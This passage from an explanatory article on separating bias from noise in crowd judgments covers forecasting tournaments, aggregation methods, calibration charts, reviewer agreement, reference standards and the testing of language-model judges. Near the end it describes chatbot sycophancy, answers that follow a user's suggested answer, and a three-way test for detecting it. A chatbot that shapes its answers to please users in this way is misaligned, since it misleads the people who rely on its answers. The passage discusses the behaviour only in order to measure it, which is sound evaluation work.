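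Satopää and colleagues applied it to forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for the European Union by the end of 2011. The researchers arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so bias had the same meaning across questions. Each comparison used between 87 and 191 questions.

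About a fifth of the changes being forecast happened, and most groups of forecasters overestimated the chance of change. Removing all noise would have cut the error score by roughly half, while either removing the bias or supplying the missing information would have cut it by roughly a quarter. The organizers designed a training course to correct biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Working in teams did reduce bias, perhaps because the organizers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to question one another.

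Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) then used the model in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* to find out how different ways of pooling forecasts improve them. They drew 250 random crowds of each size, from 5 people to 75. For forecasters without training, averaging helped almost entirely by removing noise. In one analysis, removing noise cut the error score by 0.07, but averaging also added some bias and lost some information, which raised it by 0.02. Larger crowds improved the forecasts slightly more, mostly by reducing noise, but did not overcome the average's bias toward 50%.

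Averaging probabilities can add bias because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, so noise can raise a 1% forecast a lot but barely lower it. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the average is 25.5%. The researchers avoided this by converting each probability to a point on a bell curve, averaging the points and converting back, which gives 12% in this example. This method removed only noise and left the forecasters' own bias about the same.

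Three other methods did reduce bias:

- In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast.
- A Bayesian method estimates how much of the disagreement reflects different knowledge, and usually pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%.
- Recalibration learns a correction from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known.

The Bayesian method did not use outcomes, so its success depended on the forecasts being too close to 50%. Forecasts that were too extreme would have needed to move toward 50% instead. Recalibration based on past outcomes could have corrected either error.

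Some of the large share of error that the model attributes to noise may also be bias on individual questions. If most forecasters answer too high on one question and too low on another, the two errors cancel in the model's single figure for bias, and much of this error can appear as noise. Averaging more people's answers to either question would not remove it.

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) used a simpler check, comparing economists' forecasts with those of simulated forecasters who had no bias. The simulated crowd was more accurate than every one of its members in about 16% of cases, while the real crowd was in only about 2%. A statistical test showed that 85% of the economists' pooled forecasts were unlikely to have come from unbiased forecasters. But the test examines each pooled forecast separately, and an unforeseeable recession would also put every economist on the same side of the actual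 outcome. The test therefore provides good evidence of shared error on particular questions, but not of a persistent bias in one direction.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | A consistent lean up or down | Opposite errors on different kinds of item |
| Error rates by group | More false alarms or misses for one group | Errors that the reference standard shares |
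| Changing only the group named in an item | A reaction to the name itself | A reaction to dialect, topic or anything else that goes with the group |
| Swapping the order of two answers | A preference for the first or second position | A preference for length, confidence or flattery |
| Calibration error | Probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme | Opposite errors in two groups, and forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative |
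| Agreement between reviewers | Noise and unclear questions | Any error that all of them make |

Changing the named group is a good way to detect a fault like Perspective's, where the identity term itself raised the score. It would have found nothing in the first set of reoffending predictions, because those participants never saw anyone's race. Singer and colleagues show that a reviewer can treat identical items identically and still produce a gap between groups. Suppose a reviewer flags every comment that contains a swearword. If 30% of one group's comments and 10% of another's contain one, the gap is 20 percentage points. Whether that gap is a bias depends on whether the flagged comments are toxic, which changing the named group can't show.

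Averaging a judge's choices over both answer orders removes the bias toward a position but leaves other biases. Given two equally good answers, a judge might pick the longer one 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average, 60%, cancels the advantage of coming first, but the preference for length remains because the same answer is longer in both orders. Arbuzov describes the same limit for language-model judges.

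A calibration chart, which plots stated probabilities against how often the events happened, can help separate bias from noise. Bias shifts the points up or down, while noise tilts the line they form. But each group needs its own chart. If a system gives 100 comments from each of two groups a 30% chance of being toxic, and 20 of the first group's comments and 40 of the second's turn out to be toxic, the system looks perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimate is 10 percentage points too high for the first group and 10 too low for the second.

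A system can be well calibrated in every group and still have unequal error rates across groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, so a developer should decide which of the two measures matters before running the test.

### Why high agreement is no evidence of low bias

Reviewers who share a bias can agree closely, because an error they all make creates no difference between their scores. A shared bias can even increase agreement. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 100, and each reviewer's independent noise also has a variance of 100. Two reviewers' scores then correlate at 100/200 = 0.50. If all the reviewers also share a preference for long answers that is unrelated to quality and adds another 100 to the variance of their scores, that correlation rises to 200/300 = 0.67. But the correlation between a 25-person average and true quality falls from 0.98 to 0.70.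 A developer who chose reviewer instructions by how well reviewers agreed would therefore choose instructions that produced this bias over ones that didn't.

### When the only reference is another crowd

For many questions about tone, offense or good manners, the only available standard is what other people think. The verdicts of Reddit readers that served as a yardstick for sycophancy are an example. The test then measures something different:

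measured error = first crowd's bias − second crowd's bias

If both crowds score dialect comments 10 points too high, the measured error is zero even though both are biased. If the error isn't zero, at least one crowd is biased, but you can't tell which from the error alone. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, for much the same reason that ratings alone can't establish the quality of a Community Note.

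If a test scores panels against the majority answer of the pool they were drawn from, aggregation will appear to reduce bias even if the majority is wrong on every question. Larger panels will match that answer more often, and a panel of the whole pool will match it every time. A separate crowd from the same population avoids the overlap but probably has the same bias.

A second crowd is more useful if it is unlikely to share the suspected error. For the dialect comments, that would be people who speak the dialect. If they score the comments 10 points lower than the first crowd did, the developer has found a problem but doesn't yet know which crowd is right. Observing whether such comments drive people out of real discussions could settle it.

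Sometimes no such fact exists. Chew and colleagues, for example, studied ambiguous sentences on which reviewers disagreed but stood by their own answers. In these cases, a developer can honestly report that pooling brought the labels closer to the opinion of a named group, but not that it made them less biased.

### References from outside the crowd

Experts are the usual alternative. They may know what the crowd doesn't, but they often share the same training. A panel of dietitians who all rely on a table that omits cooking oil would confirm a crowd's mistake of leaving it out. Experts' judgments are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Both times, according to Arbuzov, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

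Random errors in the experts' reference answers make an improvement look smaller than it is. If pooling raises accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 75% to 95%, and the experts are wrong about a random 10% of the items, the measured accuracy rises only from 70% to 86%. Using several independent expert panels can reduce these random errors, but not a bias the panels share.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the item, so Satopää and colleagues could use them to separate bias from noise. But outcomes take time, and records of them can be biased, as rearrest records may be. Advice can also change the outcome, as when a warning prevents the predicted accident.

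Often the outcome is known only for the people who were selected. An employer, for example, never sees how rejected applicants would have done. The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for such cases. If the selected members of one group later do better than those of another, they probably had to meet a higher standard. Arbuzov cites a study of early-stage investment in which, among the startups that a male investor had shown interest in, those led by women did better. But the groups may differ in quality to begin with, which can produce the same pattern without any bias or hide a real bias.

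Checking whether a crowd's answers are logically consistent requires no reference answers. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. If a crowd gives 60% to "the bill will pass" and 60% to "the bill will not pass", its answers are too high by 10 points on average, whatever happens to the bill. This makes consistency a good check for the tendency to say yes. Arbuzov mentions twelve language models that matched the accuracy of 925 human forecasters but had this tendency, and averaging didn't remove it. However, consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who thinks that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time can give 36% to two heads in two flips and 64% to any other result, which adds up to 100%.

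Items with known correct answers allow the most complete test, especially if reviewers judge each one more than once. Suppose the correct score for an answer is 50. One reviewer scores it 58, 60 and 62 on different days, and another scores it 66, 68 and 70. Each person's scores vary by a couple of points, which is noise. Their averages are 10 and 18 points too high, which is bias. Averaging those errors over many reviewers and items gives the bias the reviewers share. Arbuzov recommends this method for language-model judges, which can score the same item repeatedly without remembering it. But people may remember their first answer, or recognize a test item and take more care over it, and a model may have seen the correct answer in training. Items with undisputed answers also tend to be easier than the ones a developer most needs to check.

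These references fail in different ways, so using two is worthwhile. If reviewers seem too strict by both the experts' judgement and later outcomes, an error in one reference is less likely to explain the result.

### Testing the system's advice

Tests on labels don't show how a system will behave after training. Reward training can strengthen a preference, as the chatbot examples showed, and the classifiers that learned from the blood-cell labels were less well calibrated than the labels.

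Chew and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training can also turn random mistakes into a bias. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and each reviewer mislabels 10% of comments, with the same error rate for toxic and harmless ones. Because most comments are harmless, 14% of the labels will be "toxic", and a model trained on them will overestimate how common toxicity is nearly threefold. Using the majority label from five independent reviewers would lower the share labeled toxic to about 6%. Aggregation reduces the bias in the model's advice in this case because the bias came from independent mistakes.

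To measure that effect, a developer can train one system on single labels and another on pooled labels, then test both on the same new items. A fair comparison uses the same number of individual labels for both. With 5,000 labels, one system could learn from 5,000 comments with one label each and the other from 1,000 comments with five each. Although pooling makes each label more accurate, the second system might do worse because it learns from fewer kinds of comment.

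A single accuracy score isn't enough to show whether aggregation reduced a bias. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the bias-information-noise model to language models trained with different formulas for rewarding forecasts. The language model that gained most from reduced bias was not the one that gained most from better information, although some of these estimates changed with the evaluation method.

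For a chatbot, the developer should also ask each factual question three ways: neutrally, with the user suggesting the right answer, and with the user suggesting a wrong one. If the chatbot's answers follow the suggestions, it is sycophantic on those questions. This test does not depend on whether people approve of the answers.

Finally, people may not use the advice as the developer expects. Berger and colleagues found that people often keep their first opinion when correct advice contradicts it, so a large improvement in a system can make a small difference to decisions. The effect also depends on who is deciding. Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree beat showing people the advice by 8 percentage points for the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. Results from skilled volunteers may therefore not hold for ordinary users.

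Measuring bias on the same items at every stage shows where it enters. If comments written in dialect score 10 points too high in individual labels, 10 in pooled labels and 14 in the trained system, pooling did not change the bias and training added 4 points. If moderators score those comments 4 points too high on their own and 7 after seeing the system's scores, the advice has made their judgement of those comments worse, even if it has made them more accurate about everything else.
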